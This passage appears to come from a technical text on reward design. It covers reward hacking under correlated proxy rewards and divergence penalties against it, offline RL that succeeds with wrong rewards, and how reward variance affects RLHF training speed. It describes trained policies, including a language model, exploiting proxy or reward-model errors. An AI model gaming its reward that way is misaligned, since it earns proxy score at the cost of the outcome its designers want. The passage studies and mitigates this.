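Collecting more recordings of the same kind helps only if it makes δ small compared with 1/κ. If a situation never appears in the recordings, κ is unbounded, and even perfect accuracy on the recordings doesn't protect the learner. A reward that the policy can exploit through a trigger is dangerous for the same reason, because training makes a rare feature common.

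*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this dependence into its definition of reward hacking. The definition starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or a language model before reinforcement learning. An observed reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits, however much the two rewards differ elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

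In one traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars influence the flow of traffic. The designer wants to reduce total commuting time but rewards the vehicles' average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy to maximise speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. They found the same pattern in simulations of pandemic control and blood glucose regulation, and in training a language model from human feedback.

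A penalty for leaving the behaviour of the base policy can prevent this. Let μ₀(s, a) be the share of its time that the base policy spends on action a in state s, and μ(s, a) the share for the new policy, with later times discounted. The chi-squared divergence between them is

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ₀(s, a) − 1.

The χ² divergence of the new policy from the base policy is 0 if the two behave alike and very large if the new policy does things the base policy hardly ever did. A policy that spends all its time on something the base policy did 1% of the time has a χ² of 99.

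Let g be the improvement in observed reward over the base policy and h the improvement in true reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

h ≥ (g − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

With a correlation of 0.8 and an observed improvement of 1, the true improvement is at least 0.19 if χ² is 2. If χ² is 9, the bound is −1, so the true reward could have fallen by one standard deviation. A weaker correlation requires a stronger penalty.

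The usual KL penalty for language models compares the probabilities of actions. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend comparing visit counts, because a slight change in actions can take an agent to very different states. In their experiments, penalties on visit counts led to a higher true reward in every environment. In some environments, penalties on actions were hard to tune because they either failed to prevent reward hacking or kept the policy from improving. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) adopts Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking and assumes that only the true reward's correlation with the proxy is known.

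### Wrong rewards that still train good policies

Limited coverage can also protect a learner from a wrong reward. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues replaced the rewards in such recordings with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several datasets for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the agents still learned to hop well. Many did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and some did better than agents trained on the true reward.

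The negated reward ranks all policies in reverse, so an agent that trained on it by trial and error would learn to do badly.

Two conditions together explain the result. Offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, meaning they treat anything outside the recordings as if it will turn out badly. This gives the agent a strong incentive to stay in recorded situations for as long as possible. The recordings also have a helpful bias. A Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the long recordings are mostly the good ones, and the agent has to keep hopping to stay within the recorded situations.

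Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximises the reward it was given among policies that stay within the data. The reward only has to rank these policies reasonably well, and errors in how it ranks other policies would not affect the result. If all the policies that stay within the data are nearly optimal, any reward will lead to a nearly optimal policy.

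They trained about 16,000 agents with five algorithms, and the failures fit this explanation:

- On HalfCheetah, a running robot whose recordings all last 1,000 steps, length carries no information about quality. With wrong rewards, the agents mostly did no better than simple imitation of the recordings.
- Some Hopper and Walker2d datasets mix the behaviour of many policies, so an agent can stay within the data in good ways or bad ones. Agents with wrong rewards generally did worse there than agents with the true reward.
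- Less pessimistic algorithms were less reliable. One of them, CQL, failed almost completely with wrong rewards on all the Walker2d datasets.

More varied recordings usually help because they may contain better behaviour, but when the reward is unreliable they can hurt by giving the agent more policies to misrank. A harmful bias in the recordings is also hard to remove, because correcting the reward labels may not change what the agent learns.

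The result also makes rewards harder to evaluate. If an agent does well after offline training on a measured reward, the cause may be the recordings rather than the reward. Li and colleagues recommend training on deliberately wrong rewards as a control, much as Kostrikov and colleagues did with a constant reward on Hopper.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a learner with a limited training budget needs a reward that both ranks policies correctly and distinguishes clearly between the things the learner currently does. The argument so far has assumed that a correct ranking is enough.

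A language model can be trained on the scores of a reward model. The reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs of answers that it puts in the right order. Its reward variance is the variance of its scores over the answers that the language model would currently write to a question. A reward model can order every pair correctly but give nearly the same score to all the likely answers, so its accuracy is perfect while its variance is close to zero.

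The policy gradient shrinks with the reward variance, so training starts slowly. Razin and colleagues prove that it also can't speed up quickly. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

(reward variance)^(−1/3).

If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower limit on training time is ten times as high. The limit applies to both the true reward and the observed one.

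Conversely, a language model can learn quickly from a very inaccurate reward. If a reward model gives one excellent answer a high score but puts nearly all other pairs of answers in the wrong order, the language model soon learns to write the excellent answer, provided it already writes it occasionally. Razin and colleagues prove that learning can be faster by any margin with such a reward than with a perfectly accurate one, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. This fits the 2e argument, in which mistakes among poor policies do no harm as long as the best policy is still ranked first.

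They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. A high-quality reward model served as the true reward. They trained five other reward models on its judgements, varying the share of training data that came from Pythia's own answers. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which kept the answers in the same order but moved their scores closer together. The table gives four of the seven rewards, all put on the same overall scale.

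| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained only on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Reward model trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes through the data, even training on the uncompressed true reward did worse than training on one of the learned reward models. The learned models lost this advantage with longer training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under them and could fall when the language model exploited their mistakes.

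After one pass through the data, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy does harm, because the comparison covers only a handful of rewards, one of which was designed to be accurate and slow. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the increase best, with a correlation of 0.94.

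High variance does not help if the reward is wrong. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every language model. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but not the largest rise in the true reward. The best of the four also differed between language models, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's.

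The strict pose reward gave nearly equal scores to all poses far from the expert's, and the simulated walkers may have trained slowly under it for the same reason.

### Which algorithms cancel scale

Rescaling all rewards by a constant c multiplies the reward variance by c². Whether this affects training depends on how the algorithm uses the reward.

| Method | Use of the reward | Effect of multiplying rewards by c |
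|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Multiplies each update by the return | Updates are c times as large |
| RLOO, used by Razin and colleagues | Subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same question | Updates are c times as large |
| GRPO | Subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation | None |
| Q-learning with greedy choices | Picks the action with the highest estimate | None on which action is highest |
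| Training with a fixed KL penalty on the unnormalised reward | Weighs the reward against the penalty | The final policy changes |

For REINFORCE and RLOO, a designer can undo the change by adjusting the learning rate. Optimisers such as Adam, which divide each update by the recent size of the gradient, make most of this adjustment automatically.

Normalising within a group also removes differences in spread between questions. If four answers have rewards of 0.50, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.51, GRPO turns them into −1, −1, 1 and 1, as it would with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The drawback is that when the 0.01 difference is only measurement noise, GRPO gives that noise as much weight as the difference between a right and a wrong answer. The theorem of Razin and colleagues describes the ordinary gradient, without dividing by the group's standard deviation.

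Dividing all the rewards in a group by the same number can't make their spacing more even. For rewards of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 1.00, the normalised values are about −0.62, −0.58, −0.53 and 1.73. The best answer stands out, but the learner gets almost no information about the order of the other three. If the language model writes the best answer only once in thousands of attempts, most groups won't contain it.

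With a fixed KL penalty, the scale of the rewards affects where training ends as well as how fast it gets there. If the penalty has weight λ, the best policy under the combined objective gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/λ), where r is the answer's reward. If two answers start out equally likely, their rewards differ by 0.5, and λ is 0.1, the better answer ends up about 148 times as likely as the other. If a faulty channel halves the rewards, the ratio falls to about 12, even though the ranking of policies by expected reward hasn't changed. Halving λ as well would restore the original result.

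Scale and spread don't matter when a developer uses the reward only to choose the best of several finished answers. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this purpose. A developer using their compressed reward, which made training slow, would therefore choose the same answers as one using the true reward.
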